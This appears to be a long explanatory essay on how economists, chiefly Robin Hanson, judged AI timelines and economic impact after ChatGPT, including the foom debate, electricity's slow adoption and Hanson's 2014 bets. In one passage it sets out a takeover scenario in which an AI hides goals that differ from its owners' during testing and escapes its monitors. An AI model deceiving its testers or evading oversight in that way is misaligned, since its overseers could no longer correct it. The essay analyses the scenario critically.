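# How slow-takeoff economists responded to language models after ChatGPT

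## Who these economists are and what they expected before ChatGPT

Robin Hanson, Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen are economists at George Mason University. For different reasons, all three expect artificial intelligence to change the economy more slowly than many of the people who build it do. Their views drew new attention after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a language model (a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues). Newspapers began to cover forecasts of human-level machines within a decade or so, which had once been a fringe interest. The economists responded with essays and, in some cases, bet money on their views.

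Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Writers disagree about exactly what counts as AGI, and this explains much of their dispute. If one forecaster requires a machine to pass hard exams and another requires machines to do most paid jobs, they can look at the same system and predict AGI decades apart.

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from a minor influence on the world to a dominant one. In a slow takeoff, the effect builds over years or decades across the whole economy, without a sudden jump by one system. Economists often reach this view by thinking of AI as a general-purpose technology that, like steam or electricity, spreads across the economy but needs complementary changes before it brings large benefits. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came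 after they redesigned their buildings around many small motors, which took decades.

### Hanson and the 2008 debate

Before he wrote about the economics of AI, Hanson worked in the field as a researcher, from 1984 to 1993 according to *Robin Hanson*, his contributor page at Reason. He already expected a long wait in 1998. In an article that year, whose abstract appears in his *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he read historical trends as pointing to a much faster mode of economic growth in roughly another century and a half, though he allowed that some new technology might bring the change sooner.

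Hanson's gradualism is mostly about how long the wait for faster growth will be and how many parties will share in the change. He thinks the change itself could be quick. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he pointed out that each earlier switch to a faster era took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. The switch to farming took a few millennia, and the switch to industry took a few centuries. An economy that grows at 4% a year doubles in about eighteen years, so another switch that followed this pattern would take less than two decades once it began. His book *The Age of Em* describes one way it could happen, through brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to behave as those people would.

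The second of these was the subject of his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who was warning that a powerful AI could destroy humanity. The debate took place in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, and the posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky argued that an AI good enough at AI design could rewrite itself, and that the rewritten version would be better at the next rewrite. He compared this to using a bond's interest to buy more bonds, which produces compound growth instead of the same sum every year. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of his positions from near the end of the debate, he expected such an AI to climb close to the limits of its hardware quickly by human standards, but added that a two-year climb would support his argument just as well. Hanson objected that an AI which became visible after one year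 would leave the world a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. His argument depended on the whole climb happening inside one project, ahead of everyone else, a scenario nicknamed "foom".

Hanson argued against this idea. He imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and then suddenly expands to dominate most industries. The closest real case he found was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be used this way and whose team had publicly demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing by 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community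 of builders and users. He also listed conditions under which one competitor gets far ahead of the rest. Leaks of information and shared standards hold the leader back, and he thought both had grown stronger since farming began.

This view rested on a reading of history. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson counted only three sudden and lasting jumps in the world's growth rate over the last few million years: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. By his account, the gains were spread more evenly each time, and the jumps came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. Yudkowsky complained that anyone can pick a favourite set of past cases and refuse to leave it, a habit he called "reference class tennis". Hanson replied that he was claiming only a "useful if weak" starting point, not the one true analogy, and that concepts economists had tested on real growth deserved more trust than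 newly invented ones. That seems fair, but three events are very few from which to infer a trend in equality, and the first, in which one species displaced its rivals, seems to fit Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. Yudkowsky later moved some way towards the economists' methods. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he proposed that each side write down its view as a curve of returns on investment in intelligence and state which curves were already inconsistent with history.

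The two met again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital to debate whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. According to Hanson's *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the audience voted 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky before the debate and 33 to 32 for Hanson afterwards. Hanson made little of the win, since contrarians usually gain votes in such debates and twenty fewer people voted the second time.

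Neither position implies a date, since a foom could come in a hundred years and a broad, shared takeoff could begin next month. The best pre-ChatGPT record of Hanson's views on timing is an interview he gave eleven years after the debate.

### The 2019 interview

AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, interviewed Robin Hanson on 5 September 2019. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several, and said that people were putting their effort into AI safety too early. He gave two general reasons for postponing work, that people will know more later and that resources saved now will achieve more then. He compared early safety work to founding a field to study nuclear war in the year 1000. He thought most useful safety work starts from a concrete design. Engineers can examine a particular nuclear plant to see which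 pipe might burst, but they cannot do that with a sparse description of some future machine. He still thought a dozen people, or even a hundred, could usefully keep asking whether the time for safety work had come. But he objected to AI risk taking up so much of the attention of people who think about the future at all, and he worried that decades of false alarms would lead the public to ignore a real one.

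He accepted that a foom would be an exception. If the decisive event may arrive suddenly, in one place, with no chance to correct anything afterwards, people can only prepare beforehand. The likelihood of this depends on what he called the "lumpiness" of progress, meaning how much of it comes in a few large pieces. Suppose the average wait for human-level AI is two hundred years. If it comes as one big lump that is equally likely to land in any year, the odds are 1 in 200 for next year, about 2.5% over five years and nearly 10% over twenty, which is enough to worry about. If it comes instead as the sum of many small advances, with the same average wait, the total might take 10% more or less than two hundred years, and the chance of seeing it in the next five is close to zero.

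Hanson thought the evidence favoured progress in small pieces. He cited locomotives, the best of which have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and academic citations, where the most famous papers account for a small part of the total and the pattern hardly differs between fields. Citations are a doubtful measure here, because they count how often researchers mention an idea rather than how much it improves a machine. Hanson also argued that most of the value in any toolkit lies in its many specialised tools, and he expected minds to be similar, with many small routines for situations that seldom arise. He used this argument against forecasters who extrapolated computing power. Computers had long since passed estimates of the processing power of a cockroach's brain, he said, but nobody could build a machine that did everything a cockroach does.

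He said he would change his mind if researchers found that a better architecture (the overall plan of a system) improved performance by a factor of ten or a hundred, because one team could then leap ahead of the rest. An improvement nearer 10% would not be enough for that.

Hanson thought impressive demonstrations were a poor guide to how far AI still had to go, because every boom had them. He counted earlier waves of excitement in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. He accepted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world-class Go player in 2016, was a lump, but no bigger than others in seventy years of computing. He preferred to ask veteran researchers how far their own specialty had come in twenty years. If a researcher answered, for example, that the field had covered a tenth of the distance in that time, it would need another 180 years at the same pace. Hanson's estimate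 of "at least a century" came from a calculation of this kind that he had published in 2012.

The method assumes that the pace holds. Hanson acknowledged that past experience would stop being relevant if the problems, tools and incentives changed character, and much of the argument since ChatGPT has been over whether they did. He also relied on the views of experienced researchers, who he said agreed almost uniformly that human-level AI was not close. That part of his case would weaken if researchers changed their minds.

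Hanson's proposal for tracking job automation grew out of the same distrust of demonstrations. If machines can do people's work, the effect should eventually show up in actual jobs. The American database O*NET divides employment into about 800 kinds of job, and raters had scored how automated each kind was, from one to five, over about twenty years. Hanson, who had been studying these scores, suggested that someone continue the series and watch for a change in which jobs are automated, or in how automation affects pay and employment. He said it was too early for large preparations, but that it might be time to set up a system to alert people when the time for those came.

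He saw limits to the idea. Most automation doesn't come from AI research, so someone would have to separate the automation that does from the rest. The series would also show what AI was doing in workplaces but give no information about rare catastrophes. Another problem, which matters more for what came later, is that a rating changes only after firms have bought the technology and reorganized the job around it. If that takes ten years, the series will stay flat for ten years after the machines have become good enough.

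### Late capability and late impact

In the same interview, Hanson touched on this gap and treated it as a mistake. In surveys, he noted, AI researchers put the date when most people lose their jobs about twice as far off as the date when computers can do almost everything. He found that "kind of bothersome", because if computers can do everything more cheaply, they will, and the two dates should be close. He took the difference as a sign that people answer abstract questions about the distant future carelessly.

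An economist could just as well read the gap as a forecast. Someone can expect AI to transform the economy late without expecting human-level AI to arrive late, because the transformation depends on firms, laws, customers and workers as well as machines. But if human-level AI arrives late, the transformation more or less has to be late too, since nobody can deploy what does not exist, though weaker systems might still do a good deal.

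Hanson holds both. He expects general AI to come late and its large effects to come late with it.

Cowen, who writes the blog *Marginal Revolution* with his colleague Alex Tabarrok, holds only the second. He thinks that AI systems are already very capable but that growth will respond slowly, because the rest of the economy has to adjust to them. On his view, the survey respondents who bothered Hanson need not have been confused.

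Caplan's scepticism is less theoretical. He doubts that dramatic effects are coming soon, and he is known for challenging people who make bold predictions to bet on them. This commits him to a view of only the next few years, a much shorter period than the century Hanson's view covers.

Hanson's forecasts are the oldest and most detailed of the three, while the other two positions took their present form only after language models appeared. Because the positions differ, a model that does well on a difficult exam is evidence against someone who expected capability to come late, but not against Cowen. Flat productivity figures are consistent with all three positions, so they cannot show which of the men is right about language models.

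### What a bet reveals

Caplan and Hanson both like to bet, and Hanson was already betting on computer hardware and wages in 2014. The odds of a bet imply a probability, which is the chance of the event at which the bettor would break even on average. Someone who offers 20 to 1 against an event pays $20 if it happens and collects $1 if it does not. If the chance of the event is *p*, his average loss is 20*p* and his average gain is 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* = 1/21, so the implied probability is about 4.8%. At 9 to 1 it is 10%, and at even odds it is 50%.

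Someone who offers 20 to 1 and wants to make money presumably thinks the chance is below 4.8%, and someone who accepts presumably thinks it is higher. The odds only set a limit on what each of them believes, so the offerer might put the chance at 3% or at one in a million.

Long bets need a correction for interest. Suppose the other party pays $1 at the start, and the offerer owes him $21 ten years later if the event has happened. At 5% interest the dollar will have grown to about $1.63, so the offerer breaks even at a probability of nearly 7.8%. Both sides must also consider whether the loser will pay, and what money would be worth to the winner if the event happened.

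## Hanson's reply: language models as another automation boom

Hanson responded to the alarm over ChatGPT in his post *AI Risk, Again*, published on 3 March 2023, three months after the chatbot's release. Many people in his Twitter feed thought AI companies were irresponsible for releasing such models and wanted governments to hold back further progress until researchers knew how to control AI. Much of the post repeats his side of the 2008 debate, but he now applied it to a famous product, which he thought made the worriers' case look weaker.

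### The argument of March 2023

Hanson began by writing that, if past growth trends continue, the world economy will enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. The transition will last roughly a decade, and afterwards the economy may double every few months or faster, instead of about every fifteen years as it does now. A fifteen-year doubling time means growth of 4.7% a year, while an economy that doubled every three months would be sixteen times as large after one year. Hanson thought AI was the most likely cause, whether as brain emulations or in some less human form, partly because a fully automated factory already has a doubling time of a few months, so an economy without human workers might grow at a similar pace. Another jump in growth might follow within a year or two.

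Hanson does expect AI to transform the world, but he disagrees with the worriers about timing and places the change somewhere in "the next few centuries". If the transition is equally likely to start at any point in the next three hundred years, the chance that it starts in any given decade is about 3%.

Hanson then considered how well humans could control AI-run firms. People who run organizations earn what economists call rents, meaning income beyond what it would take to keep them in the job, at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. He used the size of these rents as a rough gauge of how badly outsiders control organizations. Today's rents aren't trivial, but competition keeps them bearable, even though a large company is already a kind of "super-intelligence" compared with any one person. AI-run firms would be faster than their human owners and stranger to them, so rents might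 rise. Hanson thought that even if rents rose to two or four times today's level, humans would still have a rich and growing future, as long as each firm stayed small compared with the world economy. He didn't estimate how far rents would rise.

As in his 2019 interview, Hanson thought it was too early to work on the details, though he saw some use in improving control of existing organizations.

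The worriers reject this picture because they think one small project might "foom". Hanson wrote that for this to happen, a small venture would have to find a single, enormously powerful innovation and keep everyone else from using it. The resulting system would have to be far smarter than its rivals in nearly every important area and manage its own vast internal coordination. It would also have to be an agent with its own plans rather than a tool. Its goals would have to seem to fit its owners' goals throughout testing but turn out to be almost unrelated to them, and the people testing and monitoring it would have to fail to notice or to stop it in time.

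The seven conditions aren't independent, because a system far smarter than its rivals would also be better at managing itself, guarding its secrets and fooling its testers. Multiplying them together at even odds, which Hanson didn't do, would give a chance below 1% and be unfair to the other side. Most of the disagreement is about how likely the first big leap is, and there Hanson relied on his three past jumps in growth. He allowed that each may have come from a single innovation, but said that those were the three biggest innovations ever and that large parts of the world of the time grew together. Whether they did depends on how widely one defines "the world of the time", since Britain, where industry took off, had about 1% of the world's people in 1800.

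Hanson also argued that a decade-long transition would give ordinary software testing plenty of time to find problems. He thought chatbots were an odd reason to panic because they were so unlike the system people feared, a very broadly capable agent that improves itself and hides its intentions.

Here Hanson returned to the automation booms he had counted in 2019. He wrote that bursts of anxiety had come roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s, and that impressive new demonstrations set off each one. Each time, many people wrongly feared that machines would soon take over all human labour. Hanson thought the worriers of 2023 should have learned from those mistakes.

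Hanson's last argument was against slowing AI as a precaution. Some worriers reason that even a tiny risk of extinction justifies large cuts in AI progress, but this holds only if a slowdown merely postpones the benefits. Hanson thought progress was more fragile than that. In his view, nightmare scenarios about nuclear power led to seventy years of regulation that blocked most of its potential, and he feared the same would happen to AI.

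On 7 March he added a note on the technology itself. Some people had argued that a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) would match or beat humans given enough data and computing power. They also argued that developers could add tokens that stand for actions, so that the program could act by predicting them. Hanson supposed all this was true, but wrote that it still wouldn't be enough for a foom, because a system would also need great skill at designing and testing new architectures, and even that wouldn't guarantee one.

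The contrast with chatbots has held up least well. Developers have since built the same kind of model into agents that run programs and work through long tasks, though these agents are still some way from secretly rebuilding themselves. The condition in the March note has held up better, and it is close to where at least one economist disagrees with Hanson. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) profiled Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who thinks that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Korinek now leads research at Anthropic, a company that makes language models, so he isn't a disinterested observer. But he and Hanson agree that the thing to watch is whether machines can design better machines.

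### A boom that ends "soon"

Two years later, in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, Hanson mostly set foom aside and made a purely economic forecast. "GPT" here is economists' abbreviation for a general-purpose technology and has a different meaning from the "GPT" in ChatGPT. The essay appeared in 2025, probably in the spring, since commenters put OpenAI's value at $300 billion and discussed the *AI 2027* scenario, both of which were new that April.

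Hanson started with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when enthusiasts announced a new economy in which the old rules no longer held, and told doubters that they "didn't get it". Just before the crash of 2000, the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian published *Information Rules*, which explained much of this new economy with old principles. Other economists pointed out that steam, electricity and personal computers had all taken decades to have a large, wide effect. Hanson thought these economists were basically right. The internet did change a great deal, but much later than enthusiasts said and mostly in the ways the economists expected.

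Hanson wrote that the world has been through four cycles since 1900 in which share prices and enthusiasm for automation rose and fell roughly together. The first three stock booms ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expected the fourth to end "soon". He had joined one of the earlier booms in 1984, straight out of graduate school, "gullibly swallowing the hype", but he stayed out of this one.

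Hanson forecast that AI would take decades to have a big economic effect, by which he meant a noticeable change in the main statistics on economic growth or the share of people employed. He accepted that millions of people were already paying around $10 a month for language models and spending many hours with them. That would be a success for most products, but it is tiny next to the world economy.

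Because the details were unknown, Hanson advised people without special insight to make choices that hold up in many futures. If everyone might lose their jobs at once, he argued, someone should set up insurance against it. If self-improving agents carry a small risk of harm, the law should make developers more liable the closer they come to building one. For early warning, he suggested watching growth and employment figures, along with whatever predicts automation.

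Hanson admitted that he no longer followed the technical details as he had in the 1980s, but said he didn't need them to understand the big picture. That position is convenient and perhaps weak, because his 2019 forecast depended on AI's tools and problems staying much the same. Someone who doesn't follow the tools will be late to notice if they have changed.

Some people who share Hanson's forecast do keep up with the tools. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect the transformative effects to come "on the timescale of decades". *Lab vs. Life* examines the publication where they make this forecast as the main contrast to *AI 2027*.

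### Why electricity took forty years

Edison's first central power stations opened in New York and London at the start of the 1880s. The economic historian Paul David studied what came next in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and about 3% of homes had electric light. Motors did not supply half of factory power until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity growth sped up sharply during the 1920s, four decades after the first power stations opened, and David attributed about half of that acceleration to the spread of motors.

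Much of the delay came from the buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. To keep the machines near the shaft, owners built factories several floors high and packed the machines tightly. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor kept the shaft and the layout around it. With a separate motor on each machine, the building could be light and on one floor, the machines could stand in the order of the work, and one could be repaired without stopping the rest.

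But an owner with a sound building from 1890 had little reason to knock it down, so the new layout spread mainly as firms built new plants. Engineers and managers also had to learn how to use it, and power had to become cheap. An interviewee in TIME's *The AI tools workers will take for granted*, who had gone back to the journals of the period, said many people thought it sounded crazy to rethink the whole factory.

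The economist Brad DeLong generalizes from David's case in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* (MAMLM is his abbreviation for advanced machine-learning models). He concludes that general purpose technologies raise productivity, but that the gains are slow to appear in official statistics and vary widely between sectors.

Other technologies, though, have had lags longer or shorter than forty years. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates that steam added most to British productivity only after 1850, about eighty years later. Personal computers went on sale in the second half of the 1970s, and American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about twenty years later. If the lag keeps halving, from eighty years to forty to twenty, the next would be ten, which would put the effect of language models in the early 2030s.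 A forecast from three points with debatable start dates isn't credible, but Hanson draws trends from about as many, and this one counts against his conclusion.

### McAfee's objection

Hanson singled out one opponent, Andrew McAfee, a research scientist at MIT's business school who knows this history well. McAfee wrote a report on generative AI while he was a visiting fellow at Google. Estrada (2024) covered the report that April in *Fears over AI killing labor demand are ‘probably overblown’*. McAfee agrees that generative AI is a general-purpose technology and that steam and electricity took decades to take effect. He expects generative AI to take effect faster because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language, according to the passage Hanson quotes from Google's *A new report explores the economic impact of generative AI*.

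MIT Sloan explained the reasoning. Electrification had to wait for power lines, but people already have most of what generative AI needs, such as internet-connected devices. They can also ask it questions in English without learning to program.

Hanson replied that adding economic value with AI takes "lots more than using language and being available on the internet", and that many who have tried have reported that it is quite hard.

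Both men seem right about different parts of the delay. Before a factory could gain much from electricity, it needed a supply of cheap power and then a redesign. McAfee's two reasons apply to the first step. An accountant can start using a language model this afternoon, but if her firm still sends every document through the same four approvals, she will finish her part sooner and the document will wait longer on the next desk. To automate the approvals, the firm would have to decide who is responsible for the machine's mistakes, and easy access to a language model doesn't settle that.

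McAfee's argument could remove roughly half of the forty years. This assumes that the first twenty, when motors reached only 5% of factory power, went entirely on infrastructure and price, and that language models can skip all of it. The remaining twenty or so years of redesign, counted from ChatGPT's release, would end in the early 2040s, which is much sooner than the 2060s but still "decades".

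McAfee's report also includes an estimate that close to 80% of American jobs could see at least 10% of their tasks done twice as fast, with no loss of quality. If all tasks take equal time, doing a tenth of them in half the time saves 5% of a worker's hours, which across 80% of jobs comes to 4% of all hours. If firms captured the whole saving within ten years, productivity growth would rise by about 0.4 percentage points a year, which economists would probably notice. If it took thirty years, the rise would be little more than 0.1 points a year, which they would probably miss. Since 10% is the minimum share of tasks, the true gain could be several times larger. But on these numbers, whether the gain shows up in Hanson's statistics depends on how quickly firms adopt language models.

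An economist interviewed in Today in the Markets said electricity had its biggest effects 30 to 40 years after its introduction in America, but thought generative AI was improving faster than earlier technologies and prompting more complementary inventions, both reasons to expect its effects sooner. But fast improvement can also delay adoption, because a firm that expects a much better model next year has a good reason not to rebuild its procedures around the current one.

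A reader of Hanson's essay raised what would be the most damaging objection to it, that AI could do much of the adapting and reorganizing itself, as electric motors never could. Hanson replied that AIs wouldn't be remotely capable of such work any time soon. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* separates the question of how capable AI will become from the question of how quickly it will spread. Economists who cite the dynamo usually mean to discuss only how quickly AI will spread, but Hanson's reply depends on how capable it will become. If models learn to map a company's procedures, write the new software and train the staff, the dynamo is a poor precedent, and only someone who follows the technology will know whether that is happening.

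### How much three booms can prove

Hanson bases his argument on three past automation booms, all of which ended in disappointment. Caplan relies on a similar base rate, for new technologies in general, when he bets against dramatic claims. It is unclear how much we can infer from only three cases.

Three disappointing automation booms are only limited statistical evidence that a fourth will disappoint. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a frequency from a few trials, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Three disappointments out of three become four out of five, so the estimated chance that the fourth boom also disappoints is 80%. Even if only 37% of all automation booms fizzled, three in a row would still do so one time in twenty.

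The record of past booms also has a built-in bias. If a boom eventually leads to machines that do nearly all the work, every boom before it will have been a false alarm. People living through that boom would therefore look back on the same kind of history that Hanson describes, as would people living through another false alarm. Impressive demonstrations came with every boom, so they are weak evidence that the transformation is near. This seems to be the soundest part of Hanson's argument, but it doesn't give much reason to believe that the transformation is far off.

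The cycles also fit together less well than Hanson's phrase "roughly synched" suggests. The automation worries of the 1930s came after the crash of 1929, during mass unemployment. Those of the 1960s peaked about a decade before share prices did. The AI boom that Hanson joined in 1984 had collapsed by the early 1990s, while the stock market kept rising until 2000. The S&P 500 fell further after 2007 than after 2000, in a crash that had nothing to do with automation and doesn't appear on his list. Someone who started from a list of crashes instead of automation scares would probably not have found the pattern.

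None of this refutes the forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy. That forecast rests mainly on how slowly steam, electricity and computers changed the economy, and it would be just as strong without Hanson's remarks about the stock market.

### What a crash would reveal

As of late October 2026 the crash had not come. An Oxford researcher wrote in *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026) that it was still a matter of "when, not if". The researcher put investment in the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion and expected a crash to hit retirement savings and consumer confidence. Hanson's "soon" has no end date, so this part of his forecast can't be proved wrong, though it becomes less useful each year the boom continues.

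If the crash comes, it will certainly affect the public debate. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* that it might damage the credibility of people who say AGI is imminent, and hoped it would lead to some soul-searching. It is less clear that a crash should change the debate, because share prices depend on expected profits, and profits can disappoint for reasons unrelated to what the models can do. Companies with equally good models may compete the price down to cost, which is bad for shareholders but very good for customers. Interest rates may rise, or builders may put up data centres faster than customers can find uses for them.

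Starting in 2000, the Nasdaq index, full of internet companies, lost more than three quarters of its value in two and a half years. The number of internet users kept growing, from roughly 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. American productivity grew about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and nearly twice as fast from 1995 to 2004, both before and after the crash. Economists credit much of the increase to computers and networks. So the enthusiasts were partly right about the technology, even though investors were wrong about particular companies. Hanson's statement that the old school was "basically right" leaves out a burst of growth that happened more or less when the enthusiasts said it would.

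A crash would be better evidence for Hanson's view if customers caused it, for instance by cancelling subscriptions because the models couldn't do the work. A crash could also slow AI down directly, since companies pay for ever larger models with investors' money. Hanson's forecast might then come true partly because of the crash, even if he was wrong about the technology.

### The innovation pause

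Hanson ended the 2025 essay by saying that transformative AI will probably arrive eventually, unless innovation pauses first. He worked out the reasoning in two earlier posts.

In *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*, Hanson argued that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the economy. Birth rates are falling, so the world's population will peak and then shrink, and the economy with it. He cited a model by the economist Chad Jones in which output is *Y* = *A*<sup>*a*</sup>*N*, where *A* is the level of technology and *N* the population, and technology improves at a rate proportional to *N*<sup>*b*</sup>*A*<sup>*c*</sup>. If *N* falls exponentially, the growth rate of *A* falls towards zero, and consumption per person levels off. One reader objected that fewer people would just innovate more slowly. That's true in any given year, but if the amount of innovation falls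 by a constant proportion each year, the total from then on is finite.

*How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* puts a number on that total. Hanson imagined two economies of equal size, one that doubles every *D* years and one that halves every *H* years. The shrinking economy produces a finite amount over all future time. The growing one produces the same amount in

*T* = *D* log₂(1 + *H*/*D*)

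years. He assumed that growth turns to decline in thirty years, and took *D* as 23.9 years, the average since 1980 (in March 2023 he had used fifteen). With 1.48 children per woman the population halves every sixty years. Then *T* is about 43, and the world has 30 + 43 = 73 years' worth of innovation left, as much as steady growth would bring by 2097. With 1.68 children the total is 92 years' worth, and with 1.05 it is 58.

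Hanson thought it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI by then. Cheap human-level AI would cancel the pause, because machines could replace the missing people. The pause therefore makes the outcome more lopsided than his March 2023 forecast suggested. If the great transition needs between zero and 300 more years of ordinary innovation, with every length equally likely, and about 73 years remain before the pause, the chance that the transition comes first is roughly one in four. Otherwise it comes only after population recovers, plausibly many centuries later.

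Others besides Hanson support the idea that fewer people means fewer ideas. SIEPR's *A shrinking global population could slow technological progress* reports Jones's point that countries can offset a smaller population by moving more people into research, but only up to a limit. The argument is weakest in assuming that people remain the main source of new ideas until machines match them completely. Hanson's formula doesn't account for an AI that does half of a researcher's work, which would extend the deadline.

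### Hanson in 2026

Hanson has since turned to other subjects. Nearly all of the twelve posts he published between 18 September and 26 October 2026 are about culture and morality, especially his worry that modern culture is drifting in harmful directions. Only one has AI in its title, *Don't Other AIs*, of 25 September. In it he returns to his old complaint that people fear AIs largely because they see them as outsiders. Joe Carlsmith discusses this complaint in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. In 2025 Hanson had called AIs humanity's future "mind children". Nothing in the titles or opening lines of the twelve posts suggests a new date for AI's economic impact, so his 2025 forecast seems to stand.

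Part of Hanson's view can be checked at the end of the decade. A reader of his 2025 essay invited him to bet on what the unemployment rate or AI's economic impact would be by then. Hanson answered that he would bet that neither would go far outside its usual range, but he gave no figures or odds.

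## Hanson's 2014 bets on computer hardware and wages

Hanson had been more exact in late 2014, when he published odds on four economic statistics. Elon Musk had just warned that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most, and many people expected computers to take over far more jobs soon. They often cited a 2013 paper in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk. Hanson discussed the paper in his Reason review of a book by Martin Ford, and asked why jobs and growth shouldn't just stay within the range people had seen before.

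Hanson turned the question into bets in *AI Boom Bet Offers* (Hanson, 2014). He reasoned that if new software will soon let computers do many more jobs, firms will want much more of that software and will need computers to run it, so demand for hardware should rise too. A big wave of automation should therefore appear in hardware figures, even if nobody can count the lost jobs directly. He would have preferred to bet on software sales and on worldwide figures, but he found such statistics hard to find.

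### The terms

Hanson offered 20 to 1 that computer and electronics hardware would not rise above 5% of the US economy by 2025. Its share had fallen from 2.3% in 1997 to 1.56% in 2012, so it would have had to more than triple. Nobody accepted at first, but a few days later a Twitter user, @harryh, bet $50 against Hanson's $1,000. Another user, Sam, thought 20 to 1 was too cautious and offered 30 to 1, or $300 against $10, to as many as five people.

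Hanson also bet the blogger Chris Hallquist $1,200 to $100 that the US labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, would not fall below 40% by 2025. The share had dropped from 64% to 58% in a decade. Hanson didn't think automation was the main cause, but he thought the other causes might push the share down further, which is probably why he offered Hallquist less generous odds.

Later the same day, Hanson offered two more bets on what students study, presumably because a software boom would draw more of them into computing. He recorded no taker for either bet.

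| Event Hanson bet against, by 2025 | Latest figure he gave | Odds | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware above 5% of the US economy | 1.56% (2012) | 20 to 1 | 4.8% |
| Labour share below 40% | 58% | 12 to 1 | 7.7% |
| More than 200,000 computer science graduates a year | 43,000 (2010) | 10 to 1 | 9.1% |
| Computer science and engineering above 15% of graduates | 7.9% (2010) | 8 to 1 | 11.1% |

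Sam's 30 to 1 implies 3.2%. All of these are only upper limits on what the two men believed.

### Who won

On 1 January 2025, Hanson added a line to the post saying that he had won "the bet" but that Hallquist was "nowhere to be found".

Hanson was right about the result. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a labour share of 53.8% for the last quarter of 2025, which is the relevant figure if "by 2025" gave Hallquist until the end of that year. The share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Each figure was the lowest up to that point in a series that starts in 1947, so Hanson was also right that the share might keep falling. But by the end of 2025 it had fallen less than a quarter of the way from 58% to 40%.

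Hallquist's disappearance cost Hanson $100 and shows why bettors should account for the risk of not being paid. If Hanson had expected only a 50% chance of collecting, his average gain from winning would have been $50 instead of $100, and his break-even probability would have been 4% instead of 7.7%. A bettor who is honest and easy to find should therefore want better odds when the other party may be dishonest or hard to find.

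Hanson's note mentions only Hallquist, so it settles only the bet on the labour share. Hanson also won the hardware bet with @harryh. The series he seems to have used is in *Gross Domestic Product* (2025), a table from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts. Dividing its figures by total US output gives Hanson's percentages for 1997 and 2003, though the figure for 2012 is now about 1.4%, probably because of later revisions. In 2024 American makers of computers and electronics added $299.8 billion of value, about 1% of the economy. They would have had to produce nearly five times as much to reach 5%. The table ends in 2024, but they almost certainly did not grow that much in 2025.

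The degree offers never became bets, but Hanson would almost certainly have won those too. His numbers match the bachelor's degree counts from the National Center for Education Statistics (2023), which show 108,503 computer science degrees in 2021–22. Computer science and engineering together made up 12.4% of all bachelor's degrees. The National Student Clearinghouse counted 112,720 computer science graduates a year later. The number had just grown by 4.3%, and it would have had to grow by a third in each of the next two years to pass 200,000 by 2025.

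Hanson came closest to being wrong about computer science degrees, which rose to more than two and a half times their 2010 number. The hardware share, on which he had offered the longest odds, fell.

### What the hardware series leaves out

Hanson's statistic measures how much value American manufacturers add, whereas his argument is about how much hardware firms buy. The two would move together if the United States made most of its own computers, but it imports most of the machines in its data centres.

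If an American company buys $1 million of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, but so do imports, which accountants subtract, so American output doesn't change. ColoradoBiz reported a similar example from Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If a shop pays $500 for a Chinese sofa and sells it for $1,000, US output includes mostly just the $500 difference. Hanson's series excludes the servers because no American factory made them.

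AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis study reported in Fortune (2026). *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) explains why the boom leads firms to import so much equipment. Each generation of equipment is much cheaper for what it can do than the last, but a firm benefits only if it keeps buying the new generation.

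Three other economists at the Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), estimated AI's contribution to economic growth after imports in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. The national accounts have no line for AI, so they built their estimate from software, data centres, power facilities and computers. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reported that they attributed to AI about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annual growth rate in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts.

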